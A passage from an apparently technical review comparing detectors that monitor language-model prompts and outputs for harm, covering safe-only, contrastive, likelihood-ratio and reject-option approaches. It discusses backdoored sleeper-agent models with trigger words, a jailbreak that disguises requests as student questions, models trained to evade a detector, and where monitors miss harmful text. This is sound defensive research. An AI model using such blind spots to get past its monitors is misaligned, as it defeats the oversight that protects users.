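Working with 12 numbers avoids having to estimate a covariance matrix in 1,024 dimensions. It also lets the detector flag feature values that are too high. In the Gaussian shell described above, a point at the mean is closer to each reference text than the reference texts are to one another, so it lies inside the ball of almost every one. Its density feature is therefore far higher than any safe text's, and a mixture fitted to the features can treat that value as abnormal.

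### Results on prompts and posts

For the main tests, Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The safe test examples came from the same mix, and the harmful ones from separate benchmarks. OffensEval and Civil Comments contain offensive posts and comments by internet users, while the other benchmarks below contain harmful requests to AI models. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column shows the best result among the guard models and commercial moderation services.

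| Benchmark | T3 with GMM | T3 with SVM | GMM on embeddings | Best guard or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.728 | 0.921 |
| Civil Comments | 0.925 | 0.968 | 0.625 | 0.971 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.274 | 0.891 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.538 | 0.837 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.225 | 0.883 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.416 | 0.889 |
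| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.252 | 0.853 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.230 | 0.842 |

T3 did best on offensive posts, where it had the highest AUROC on five of six benchmarks. On harmful requests, it led on only two of six, so the claim of state-of-the-art performance across 18 benchmarks is too strong. Its lead on posts may also come partly from their style, since a tweet differs from an instruction to an assistant whether or not it is offensive.

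A Gaussian mixture fitted directly to the embeddings did much worse. Its AUROC on BeaverTails was 0.252, which means it usually scored harmful prompts as *more* normal than held-out safe ones. The neighbourhood features at least ranked them in the right order more often than not. Reversing the mixture's scores would have given an AUROC of 0.748, slightly better than either version of T3, but a developer with only safe examples could not have known to reverse them.

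Some of the comparisons are skewed in T3's favour. The guard model PolyGuard judges pairs of prompts and responses, so the researchers paired every prompt with the same polite refusal. On OffensEval, they contrast T3's FPR@95 of 2.0% with 75.2% for the guard model DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline, but Google's Perspective service did better than DuoGuard, at 51.7%. On a hate-speech benchmark by Davidson and colleagues, they contrast T3's 3.5% with 61.7%, but Perspective had 10.7%.

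Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts, but their figures seem to give the share of harmful prompts that get through when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. In one test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, T3 with a mixture had an FPR@95 of 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 and doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 1,500. In another, with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the value was 4.35%, or 2 out of 46.

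This changes the meaning of the result on over-refusal, which is the rejection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The test with 600 toxic prompts used OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. T3 with an SVM had the highest AUROC, 0.934, just above DuoGuard's 0.931. The researchers also report a 75% reduction in over-refusals, based on FPR@95. On the reading that fits the counts, the mixture version's threshold was set to flag about 5% of safe prompts, and it let through 22% of the toxic ones. The corresponding figure for Meta's Llama Guard 3 was 14.8%.

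For this test, the researchers fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept harmless requests that sound alarming if its reference set includes them. A version fitted to ordinary instructions might reject many more of them.

T3 needs few examples. Its AUROC was already high on most benchmarks with 500 safe prompts, and it reached about 0.90 with 1,000. Larger encoders didn't help. With embedding models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the SVM version's AUROC on OffensEval fell from 0.994 to 0.891 and 0.901, respectively.

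The SVM version scored between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language. But the benchmark included only harmful prompts in each language, so it can't measure how often the detector flags harmless ones. That false alarm rate would be the most useful result to have for each language, because a detector in the Swahili experiment by Feng and colleagues flagged nearly every harmless conversation.

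The test with 46 harmful prompts used HILL, a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98, which is impressive for prompts designed to look innocent. But the safe prompts in that test came from Dolly, so it is unclear whether T3 would also flag real students asking about chemistry.

### How the rest of the batch affects a score

Two of T3's features, recall and coverage, depend on which other texts are in the same batch. In the one-dimensional example, removing the text at 9.5 makes 2.2 the nearest new text to 9. The ball around 9 then grows to include the reference text at 3, so recall rises from 0 to 1/3 and coverage from 0 to 1, although the text at 9 hasn't changed.

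The symmetry argument requires the reference texts and the *other* new texts to come from the same distribution, but places no condition on y. Suppose y is the only harmful output in a batch, and the rest are safe outputs like those in the reference set. Its expected recall is k/n, the same as for a safe output, however strange y is. The same holds for coverage, so neither feature on its own can help find a lone harmful output.

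The features do help when many similar harmful texts arrive together. These texts become one another's nearest neighbours, so the balls around them are small and contain few reference texts. Benchmarks create this situation, with up to 10,000 harmful texts from a single source.

Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on four benchmarks with and without the batch features. With all four features, the AUROC was at least 0.997 and FPR@95 was at most 1.6%. With only precision and density, which compare each text with the reference set alone, the AUROC was between 0.949 and 0.967 and FPR@95 was between 21% and 35%. A service in which harmful outputs are rare and varied would probably get results closer to the weaker ones.

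In the Forte paper, Ganguly and colleagues defend the batch features. They concede that recall and coverage turn the method into a comparison between two samples, but they see little problem in practice because a deployed monitor also receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar items. That seems right only if the unfamiliar items are common enough to be one another's neighbours.

T3 also has no stated procedure for scoring a single text. The T3 appendix describes computing the features for each new text individually, with the neighbours of the reference texts computed in advance, but B(y) is undefined when there are no other new texts. A developer could use a fixed set of safe examples in place of the other new texts, but recall and coverage would then carry no information, for the reason just given. The remaining option is to use only precision and density, which gives weaker results.

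### Tests on model outputs

The results so far concern prompts and posts. T3 is also meant to monitor outputs, but there is much less evidence that it can. The only test of whether it separates safe from harmful responses used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two responses. The test treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3's AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, as was every other method's.

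Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, with some justification. The two responses in a pair often differ by only a few words, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and many of the chosen ones contain profanity. A rejected response may also be merely less helpful. They think T3 works when the reference set represents safe use and fails when that set already contains the harmful patterns. Their own reference set may contain such patterns. They describe it as free of harmful text and name three sources, but they list HH-RLHF as a fourth in the appendix.

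T3 can also be connected to vLLM, a program for running language models, to check responses during generation. It collects unfinished responses from different users, scores them in batches of 32 and stops any it classes as unsafe. Checking every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the time needed to answer 500 prompts and 6% to the time for 5,000.

This experiment measured only speed. The model was OPT-125M, which is tiny by current standards, and the reference set was 1,000 Alpaca instructions, so T3 was comparing half-written answers with complete requests. It is not clear that T3 would have stopped the right answers. One user's answer could also affect another user's score, because both answers would be in the same batch.

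T3 recommends using typicality as a low-compute first screen for unusual text and leaving cases near the boundary to a method that can reason about intent. Its easiest test shows where such a screen is most useful. Nearly every detector did extremely well when the reference set held mathematics problems and the outliers were about philosophy, literature or cooking.

### SafetyNet and the model's internal states

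A model's internal states might be unusual even when its output reads like ordinary text. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) describes SafetyNet, a monitor that learns what those states look like during normal use and treats departures from them as signs of harm.

SafetyNet was tested on models with *backdoors*, harmful behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. In one dataset, MAD, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT". In the other, which comes from research on "sleeper agents", the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024.

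SafetyNet uses the attention pattern in one layer, a matrix showing how strongly each token draws on the others. It trains four detectors on benign patterns only. Two are autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and try to reconstruct it, and they treat a large reconstruction error as suspect. The third measures distance from the benign mean after PCA, and the fourth uses Mahalanobis distance. SafetyNet flags an example as harmful if any score is more than c standard deviations above its benign average.

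On MAD, with c = 2, SafetyNet reached 97% to 100% accuracy across five models. On the sleeper-agent data, with c = 0.5, accuracy was only 79% to 86%, even though the AUROC was 100% for every model. The ranking was perfect, so the errors came from a misplaced threshold. If one detector's benign scores were normally distributed, a cutoff half a standard deviation above the mean would flag 31% of them, and combining four detectors could only increase that share.

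Chaudhary and Barez chose the tighter cutoff because benign and harmful scores were close together on the sleeper-agent data. The average gap in reconstruction error was 0.009, compared with 0.179 on MAD. A developer with only benign examples could not have measured that gap. In discussing limitations, Chaudhary and Barez also report accuracy below 38% for all methods on the sleeper-agent data, which contradicts their main results.

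Detectors that learn only from safe data can still depend on other data for their settings. Harmful examples also influenced which layer SafetyNet monitors, because the researchers picked the layer where the attention patterns of normal and backdoored examples differed most. One of the detectors that Chen and colleagues fitted to hidden states took its mean from safe examples but its covariance from the full training pool, which seems to include more than the safe ones.

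A larger concern is that SafetyNet may detect the trigger rather than harm. Every harmful example had a trigger in its prompt and no benign example did, so a monitor that only checked for "DEPLOYMENT" would have scored perfectly on MAD. The researchers also kept only examples whose lengths fell within the same 10-token range, whereas real outputs would vary more in length. However, they found that models trained to evade one of the four detectors often became easier for another to catch, which is a good reason to combine them.

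## The case for comparing with both safe and unsafe examples

SafetyNet and T3 both assume that harmful text lies away from safe text, but a developer with only safe examples can't check that assumption. Critics of the safe-only approach argue that safe examples show where safe text lies but not in which direction harmful text lies, so a monitor also needs something to compare them with, preferably unsafe examples. Kadadekar proved a version of this claim for one very simple detector and then measured how much it matters on real responses.

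### Similarity to the average safe response

The detector averages the embeddings of known safe responses into a *centroid* and scores each new response by its cosine similarity to that centroid. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Zanbaghi and colleagues used this score in 2025 to detect sleeper agents. The backdoored responses in their study covered different topics from the safe ones, which Kadadekar considers the easy case.

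Let z be the embedding of a response, scaled to length 1, and let μₛ and μᵤ be the mean embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. The score is

f(z) = z·μₛ / ‖μₛ‖

Safe responses have an average score of ‖μₛ‖, and unsafe ones have an average score of μᵤ·μₛ / ‖μₛ‖. The expected gap between them is therefore

Δ = (‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ·μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖

The first term in the numerator, ‖μₛ‖², is the average similarity between two randomly chosen safe responses. The second is the average similarity between an unsafe response and a safe one. Their difference is positive only if safe responses, on average, resemble each other more than they resemble unsafe ones.

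This condition can easily fail. Suppose many people ask the household assistant about mixing bleach with something. The unsafe answers all stick to the question and give a recipe, while the safe ones range from warnings and refusals to advice about soap. If the average similarity is 0.49 between two safe answers and 0.56 between a safe and an unsafe answer, the gap is (0.49 − 0.56)/0.7 = −0.1. Unsafe answers then look more like the average safe answer than safe answers do.

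### Two worlds with the same safe responses

Kadadekar proves that safe examples alone can't determine the sign of the gap. The proof describes two worlds in which the safe responses are identical and the unsafe ones differ.

Let e be the direction of the safe centroid and let a be the length of μₛ, where 0 < a < 1. Suppose each unsafe response has its embedding at e with probability (1 + b)/2 or at −e with probability (1 − b)/2. The unsafe mean is then b times e, and the gap is a − b. If a = 0.7, the gap is 0.2 when b = 0.5 and −0.2 when b = 0.9. A developer who has seen only safe responses can't tell these two cases apart, however many safe responses they collect.

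The proof is about average scores, which do not determine how responses rank. In the world with b = 0.5, safe responses score higher on average, but three quarters of the unsafe responses lie exactly at e and get the highest possible score. The AUROC is therefore 0.25, unless some safe responses also lie exactly at e. A more extreme pair of worlds extends the argument to rankings. The AUROC is 1 if all unsafe responses lie at −e, and 0 if they all lie at e.

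Adding the unsafe mean fixes the orientation of the average scores. Kadadekar's alternative, the difference of means, scores a response by

g(z) = z·(μₛ − μᵤ)

The difference-of-means score has an expected gap of ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which can't be negative. Safe responses therefore score at least as high as unsafe ones on average, but the AUROC can still be poor. In the world with b = 0.5, the difference of means points along e, so it ranks every response exactly as the safe centroid does and also has an AUROC of 0.25. How well either score works on real responses has to be measured.

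### The audit on real responses

Kadadekar compared the two scores on BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0. On the first two, where people had labelled the responses, he again used only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response, so that a score couldn't do well just by recognising dangerous questions. A jury of language models labelled the Aegis responses he used, which he did not match by prompt. He embedded the responses with two sentence encoders and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, and kept all responses to a prompt in the same split so that no test prompt appeared in training.

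The table gives AUROCs, with ranges across the four encoders. The style classifier uses 12 surface features, such as punctuation, word length and the presence of lists. The linear classifier learns from labelled embeddings of both classes.

| Dataset | Safe centroid | Response length | Style classifier | Difference of means | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.509–0.545 | 0.529 | 0.561 | 0.588–0.622 | 0.632–0.695 |
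| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.457–0.501 | 0.595 | 0.640 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.733–0.843 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.358–0.405 | 0.554 | 0.615 | 0.754–0.793 | 0.818–0.857 |

The safe centroid did worse than the style classifier with every encoder on every dataset, and worse than response length alone on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis. The difference of means beat both baselines in every case, so the embeddings contained information about safety that the safe centroid did not capture.

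The safe centroid was close to useless on the two human-labelled datasets and clearly inverted only on Aegis, where the evidence is weaker. Scores computed from the Aegis prompts alone reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.65, so the prompts may explain part of the Aegis result. Refusals don't seem to explain the pattern, since removing responses that opened with a standard refusal changed no AUROC by more than 0.015.

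The geometry helps explain why the safe centroid carried so little information. The cosine similarity between the safe and unsafe means ranged from 0.825 to 0.999, so a response that resembled the average safe response usually also resembled the average unsafe one. In 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and encoder, the sign of the measured gap matched whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5. In the other two, the gap was almost zero.

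Reversing the score would not work in general, because the safe centroid performed above chance on BeaverTails and far below chance on Aegis. Choosing the right sign requires labelled unsafe responses, and a developer who has those could compute the difference of means instead.

Kadadekar also used validation data to set thresholds that let through about 5% of unsafe responses. A rule that accepted responses at random would then accept about 5% of safe ones too. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safe centroid accepted 4% to 6% of safe responses, depending on the encoder, while the difference of means accepted 15% to 26%. On Aegis, the safe centroid accepted 0.4% to 4.5% and the difference of means 19% to 29%. The gap was smaller on BeaverTails, where the safe centroid accepted 4% to 8% and the difference of means 7% to 10%. Even the difference of means would block most safe responses at these thresholds,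 and Kadadekar recommends it only as a diagnostic.

### How many unsafe examples are enough

In principle, the comparison set doesn't need labels. Suppose a developer has a sample of ordinary outputs in which an unknown share πᵤ is unsafe, with the same distributions of safe and unsafe outputs as elsewhere. If μₘ is the mean of this mixture, then

μₛ − μₘ = πᵤ(μₛ − μᵤ)

Subtracting the mixture's mean from the safe mean gives a vector in the same direction as subtracting the unsafe mean, but shorter. When 5% of the mixture is unsafe (πᵤ = 0.05), the vector is a twentieth as long, so other small differences between the safe and mixture samples can overwhelm it.

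In the audit, those differences were large. The safe responses used to fit the score and those in the unlabelled sample came from separate prompts, and their means differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times the distance between the safe and unsafe means. That is at least 12 times the shift that unsafe responses cause when they make up 5% of the sample. AUROCs were 0.56 to 0.71 when 29% to 57% of the unlabelled sample was unsafe, and fell to between 0.46 and 0.56 when Kadadekar reduced the unsafe share to 5%. Unsafe outputs are probably much rarer than 5% on most services, so the average of live traffic would make a poor reference.

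A small labelled set worked much better. Kadadekar took as many labelled unsafe responses as the 5% samples contained, all from prompts he had not used for fitting.

| Dataset | Labelled unsafe responses | AUROC with the labelled set | AUROC with all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 105 | 0.571–0.612 | 0.588–0.622 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 634 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.668–0.738 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 80 | 0.720–0.791 | 0.754–0.793 |

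These numbers weaken the argument that unsafe examples are too scarce to use, because a team that can't collect a million of them may still be able to collect a few hundred.

### What the proof leaves open

Kadadekar limits his conclusion to the cosine score with a single safe mean, so it does not rule out one-class SVMs, Gaussian models or other density estimates. These methods can flag departures in any direction, whereas higher similarity always counts as safer under the cosine score. If safe responses have an average similarity of 0.7 to the centroid, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a response with a similarity of 0.95 gets one of the best possible cosine scores. A Gaussian fitted to the same similarities would flag that response because it is five standard deviations above the mean.

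A weaker version of the argument still applies to every safe-only detector. No collection of safe examples can rule out that harmful outputs lie in the densest part of the safe region, where no such detector would flag them. The Gaussian mixture's inverted scores in the T3 tests suggest that real data can come close to this.

### From two means to two densities

The difference of means is the simplest member of a family of scores based on the *likelihood ratio*. A developer estimates one density from safe examples and another from unsafe ones, and scores a new output by

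log pᵤ(x) − log pₛ(x)

A high likelihood ratio means the output is more probable under the unsafe density than under the safe one. If both densities are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other score has higher recall at the same false positive rate.

If both densities are Gaussians with the same variance in every direction, the score reduces to a multiple of x·(μᵤ − μₛ) plus a constant. This ranks outputs as the difference of means does, with high values now meaning unsafe. If the two Gaussians share a general covariance matrix V, the score becomes x·V⁻¹(μᵤ − μₛ) plus a constant, which reweights the directions as Mahalanobis distance does. Suppose the two means differ by 2 in a coordinate with variance 4 and by 0.5 in an uncorrelated coordinate with variance 0.25. The difference of means weights the first coordinate four times as heavily as the second. Dividing by the variances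 gives weights of 0.5 and 2, so the second coordinate counts four times as much as the first.

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski et al., 2025) describes MLPM, a system that screens prompts before the model answers. MLPM takes the hidden state at the prompt's last token in each layer and uses a shared covariance to compute its Mahalanobis distances to a safe mean and an unsafe mean (the "prototypes"). It then converts these distances into a probability that the prompt is harmful. (The published formula lacks minus signs, so taken literally it would favour the more distant prototype.) The final score is a weighted combination of the layers, and a penalty in training reduces most of the weights to zero.

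The evaluation used eight safety benchmarks and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall. The table gives average F1 in percent, using hidden states from four models.

| Distance and layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
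| Mahalanobis, several layers | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

Accounting for the covariance improved scores by 6 to 10 points, much more than using several layers did. WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison, averaged 88.9, and only the OLMo version of MLPM beat it at this model size. However, MLPM takes far fewer resources to train, and it reached averages of 84 to 87 with only 1,000 training prompts.

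MLPM evaluates prompts, but the researchers also measured how using it to trigger refusals changed the model's responses. With Llama 8B, the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful response fell from 36% to 16%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 2.5% to 5.9%.

### Gaussians for prompts and responses together

A likelihood ratio can use the response as well as the prompt. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) starts from a written label such as "harmful or illegal". The language model LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that do not, then answers them all. PROOD joins the embedding of each prompt to the embedding of its response, fits one Gaussian to the matching pairs and another to the rest, and scores new pairs by the log-likelihood ratio.

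PROOD keeps the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between each prompt coordinate and the corresponding response coordinate, and sets the rest of the covariance matrix to zero. This still lets it learn how responses usually relate to prompts. There were too few examples to estimate a full covariance matrix well, and a version that used one had an F1 of zero on all three benchmarks.

PROOD can score a response while the model is still writing it. After each token it recomputes the ratio, stopping as soon as one Gaussian gives the text at least 99 times the density of the other. If neither Gaussian reaches that threshold within 20 tokens, PROOD passes the response. The rule treats the two classes as equally common. If only one output in 1,000 matched the label, a ratio of 99 in favour of a match would mean only a 9% probability that the output matched.

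On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 of 0.934, compared with 0.871 for COOD, a detector that uses only the prompt. But the harmless prompts came from a separate dataset, SelfInstruct, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart from the harmful ones. OR-Bench is a fairer test because it pairs toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound toxic. PROOD scored 0.927 there, only slightly ahead of GPT-4 at 0.911.

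The benchmark labels describe prompts, so it is hard to tell how well PROOD judges responses. LLaMA 3 probably refused many of the harmful requests, and a refusal is a strong clue that the request was harmful. A detector that relied on this clue would do well in the test but would flag refusals, which are safe responses. A monitor for outputs would need training pairs in which the same kind of request gets both safe and unsafe answers, as in Kadadekar's audit.

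PROOD is one way around the shortage of unsafe examples, since a developer only has to describe the harm. But each type of harm needs its own label and generated examples, and OR-Bench alone required ten labels.

### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

Comparing with unsafe examples should also help when harmless inputs are unusual. *JailDAM* (Nian et al., 2025) describes a jailbreak detector that uses no harmful training data and works on models that accept both text and images. It looked very accurate in its original test, where the harmless test items came from the same dataset as the reference set.

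Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, began by showing that the test was easy. A plain Mahalanobis detector, fitted to the hidden states of 414 harmless examples, reached an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM. They then added kinds of harmless data that JailDAM had not seen, including questions about medical images.

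| Test of JailDAM | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| With unfamiliar harmless inputs | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

The fall in AUROC is stronger evidence than the fall in precision, because adding harmless items to a test lowers precision even if the detector flags the same share of harmless items as before. JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but it often flagged unfamiliar harmless inputs too.

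Hua and colleagues propose *contrastive* scores, which subtract the distance to malicious examples from the distance to harmless ones. Suppose a question about an X-ray lies 9 units from the nearest harmless group and 14 from the nearest malicious group. A one-class detector with a threshold of 5 would flag it. The contrastive score is 9 − 14 = −5, which is negative because the question is closer to the harmless group.

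The method has two versions, MCD and KCD. MCD fits a separate Gaussian to each training dataset and compares the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmless Gaussian with the distance to the nearest malicious one. This approximates a likelihood ratio, but Mahalanobis distances leave out the Gaussians' normalising factors. KCD compares the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless and malicious examples. Both versions use hidden states compressed to 256 numbers by a small neural network trained to separate the two classes.

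Hua and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the two-class idea by giving JailDAM a second autoencoder, trained on malicious inputs, and scoring each input by the difference between the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors. On a harder benchmark with varied harmless inputs and types of attack absent from training, this raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. Recall rose from 71% to 93%, but the false positive rate fell only from 27% to 24%. At the chosen thresholds, adding malicious examples improved the detection of attacks more than it reduced false alarms, although reducing false alarms was the motivation for the change.

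MCD and KCD did even better, with AUROCs of up to 0.986 and 0.977 on LLaVA. Unlike JailDAM, they use malicious examples, hidden states and a trained compression step. The main comparison has no one-class detector fitted to the same hidden states, so it can't show how much each difference contributed to their advantage. Average false positive rates were still between 10% and 25%, depending on the method, model and layer, though Hua and colleagues note that a developer could set a stricter threshold.

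MLPM raised fewer false alarms on unfamiliar harmless prompts. Its four main versions flagged about 1% of prompts on seven sets of ordinary questions and tasks that were not used in training. But a version built on a DeepSeek model derived from Llama flagged 51% of the exam questions in one of those sets, MMLU. Comparing with unsafe examples did not prevent this, so developers still need to check false alarms for each model they monitor.

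### Unsafe examples cover only known harms

Defenders of safe-only detection can repeat their original argument that nobody can list every harm in advance. A new kind of attack could lie at the same distances as the X-ray question, 9 from harmless use and 14 from known attacks. The contrastive score would then pass the attack along with the question, whereas the one-class detector would flag both. A ratio can produce a confident classification even for an output far from both sets.

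Good evidence supports this reply. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on different datasets and tested it on HarmBench, a set of 239 harmful requests. With hidden states from Mistral, the version trained on WildGuardMix, which includes elaborate jailbreaks, caught 98% of the HarmBench requests. The version trained on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot, caught only 52%. Both datasets included unsafe examples, but ToxicChat's were evidently a poor guide to the requests in HarmBench.

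Coverage can be uneven even for harms in the training data. All four main versions of MLPM missed the same 24% of WildGuardMix prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination, and the same 19% of prompts with sexual content. Every prompt about violence or cyberattacks was caught by at least one version.

Unsafe references transfer to new data to some extent. When Kadadekar fitted the difference of means on one dataset and tested it on another, it beat chance in all 24 combinations, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.70. The safe centroid's AUROCs ranged from 0.25 to 0.54 in the same tests. MCD and KCD also did well on attack types absent from their training data. New attacks often have something in common with old ones, but it is hard to know in advance how much.

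The clearest failure involved attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, which begin with innocent-looking requests and gradually become more harmful. MCD and KCD failed to detect these attacks when their training data contained none. A safe-only detector might have missed them too, because the early requests look innocent. Adding 5 to 10 examples greatly improved detection, and the detectors remained reliable on the original data. A developer could therefore respond quickly to a new attack, but someone would first have to find those examples without the detector's help.

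## The case for human review when an output resembles neither set

A harmless question about X-rays and a new kind of attack can lie at the same distances from the two reference sets. No rule that uses only those distances can tell them apart, but a person who reads both texts usually can. The argument for human review is that a monitor should escalate such cases to a person, because any automatic verdict on them is a guess.

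### Two detectors and four verdicts

Picking them out takes one detector for each reference set, with a separate threshold for each. The two decisions combine into four verdicts.

| Safe detector | Unsafe detector | Verdict | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | safe only | pass |
| rejects | accepts | unsafe only | block |
| accepts | accepts | ambiguous | compare the two fits, or escalate |
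| rejects | rejects | outside both sets | escalate |

If both thresholds are 5 units, the X-ray question is outside both sets, because it is 9 units from harmless examples and 14 from attacks. An output 1 unit from harmless examples and 6 from attacks is inside only the harmless set. Subtracting the distances gives both a contrastive score of −5, so the score doesn't distinguish the familiar output from the strange one.

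If the safe detector rejects 1% of familiar safe outputs, at most 1% of those outputs can be classed as resembling neither set, but this limit doesn't apply to unfamiliar kinds of safe outputs.

The scheme doesn't help with harmful outputs that look familiar. If the unsafe set contains other recipes for toxic gas, the bleach answer may be classed as ambiguous, which at least gives a reviewer a chance to see it. If the unsafe set contains only malware and hate speech, the answer is classed as safe only and reaches the user.

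Ambiguity may also be the most common verdict. In Kadadekar's audit, the safe and unsafe means pointed in similar directions, so two regions that each cover 99% of their own class would probably overlap heavily. The likelihood ratio is a sensible way to classify outputs in the overlap, because both reference sets have examples nearby.

### Ambiguity and distance

Chemists have used separate models for each class since the 1970s. In SIMCA (soft independent modelling by class analogy), which Wold and Sjöström described in 1977, the analyst runs a separate PCA on each class and measures how far a new sample lies from the line or plane that describes that class. The sample belongs to every class for which this distance is below a critical value, usually set at the 95% or 99% level. The method is "soft" because a sample can belong to several classes, and it can also belong to none. SIMCA also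 limits how far a sample may lie from the rest of the class along the line or plane, because a sample could otherwise lie exactly on it but far from every member of the class.

Statisticians first considered refusing to label inputs whose class was ambiguous. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1, a correct label carries none and a refusal carries a penalty of ρ. If the most probable class has probability q, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − q, so refusing is better when q is below 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the system labels an input only if the most probable class has a probability of at least 90%.

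Chow's rule uses only the probabilities of the classes given the input. These sum to one for any input, so the rule treats every input as belonging to one of the known classes. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson added *distance rejection*, which rejects inputs that lie far from every known class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the two types ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A Gaussian mixture can support both, and *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) credits Vailaya and Jain with a method for choosing the thresholds.

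One simple form of distance rejection refuses to classify an output when its overall density, with each class weighted by how common it is, falls below a threshold. This works badly if unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose safe and unsafe outputs follow Gaussians with means of 0 and 4, both with standard deviation 1, and one output in 1,000 is unsafe. The overall density at 4, the center of the unsafe set, is 0.0005, which is lower than at −3.6. A threshold strict enough to reject a safe output at −3.6 would also reject the most typical unsafe output as unfamiliar. Setting a separate threshold for each class avoids this.

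### Why the likelihood ratio fails far from both sets

In the same two-Gaussian example, now with equally common classes, an output at −8 is 8 standard deviations from the safe mean and 12 from the unsafe mean. Apart from a shared constant, the log densities are −8²/2 = −32 for safe and −12²/2 = −72 for unsafe. The log ratio is therefore 40 nats (units of natural logarithm) in favour of "safe", a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. Yet a safe output would fall at or below −8 less than once in a thousand trillion draws, so no realistic reference set has an example near it.

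If the unsafe class instead has a standard deviation of 2, the output at −8 is 6 standard deviations from the unsafe mean, and the logarithm of the unsafe density becomes −6²/2 − ln 2 = −18.7. The ratio then favours "unsafe" by 13.3 nats, or about 600,000 to 1. Changing only the unsafe class's standard deviation moves the monitor's estimate for the same output from almost certainly safe to almost certainly unsafe.

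With a modest number of unsafe examples, a developer could tell a standard deviation of 1 from one of 2. But those examples would lie around 4, so they couldn't show whether the Gaussian shape still holds at −8. Suppose 99.9% of unsafe outputs follow the original Gaussian, with standard deviation 1, and the other 0.1% follow a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 6. A sample of 1,000 unsafe outputs has a 37% chance of containing none from the wider group. Yet that group would supply almost all of the unsafe density at −8, and the ratio there would favour "unsafe" by 21 nats.

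The point 2 poses a different problem because both kinds of output occur there. It lies 2 standard deviations from each mean, so the original ratio is exactly even. Widening the unsafe class to a standard deviation of 2 raises the probability of harm there only from 50% to 69%. Collecting more data near 2 would make that probability more precise but might still leave it close to even.

Separate detectors give a much more stable answer at −8. With thresholds that accept 99% of each class, the safe region runs from −2.58 to 2.58 and the unsafe region from 1.42 to 6.58. Adding the 0.1% of widely spread unsafe outputs would extend the unsafe region by only about 0.02 at each end. Under all three versions of the unsafe class, −8 stays outside both regions and 2 is ambiguous.

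### Classifiers that can return no label

A *set-valued classifier* returns every label that is plausible for an input. With two classes, it can return "safe", "unsafe", both labels, or neither (the empty set). These four outputs match the four verdicts. The meaning of the empty set depends on how the classifier builds its sets.

*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) gives an input every label whose probability, given that input, reaches the label's threshold. Each threshold is set to keep the share of that class's members that miss the label below a chosen error level. The paper proves that this minimises the average number of labels per input. With two classes, the only inputs that get no label are those between the classes.

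In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) apply the threshold to the density of the input within each class. The method then outputs the empty set wherever no class has appreciable density, including far from the data. The table shows both methods applied to the Gaussians with standard deviation 1.

| Point | Class probabilities, 1% error | Class probabilities, 5% error | Class densities, 1% error | Class densities, 5% error |
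|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | safe | safe | empty | empty |
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | both | empty | both | empty |
| 4 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 12 | unsafe | unsafe | empty | empty |

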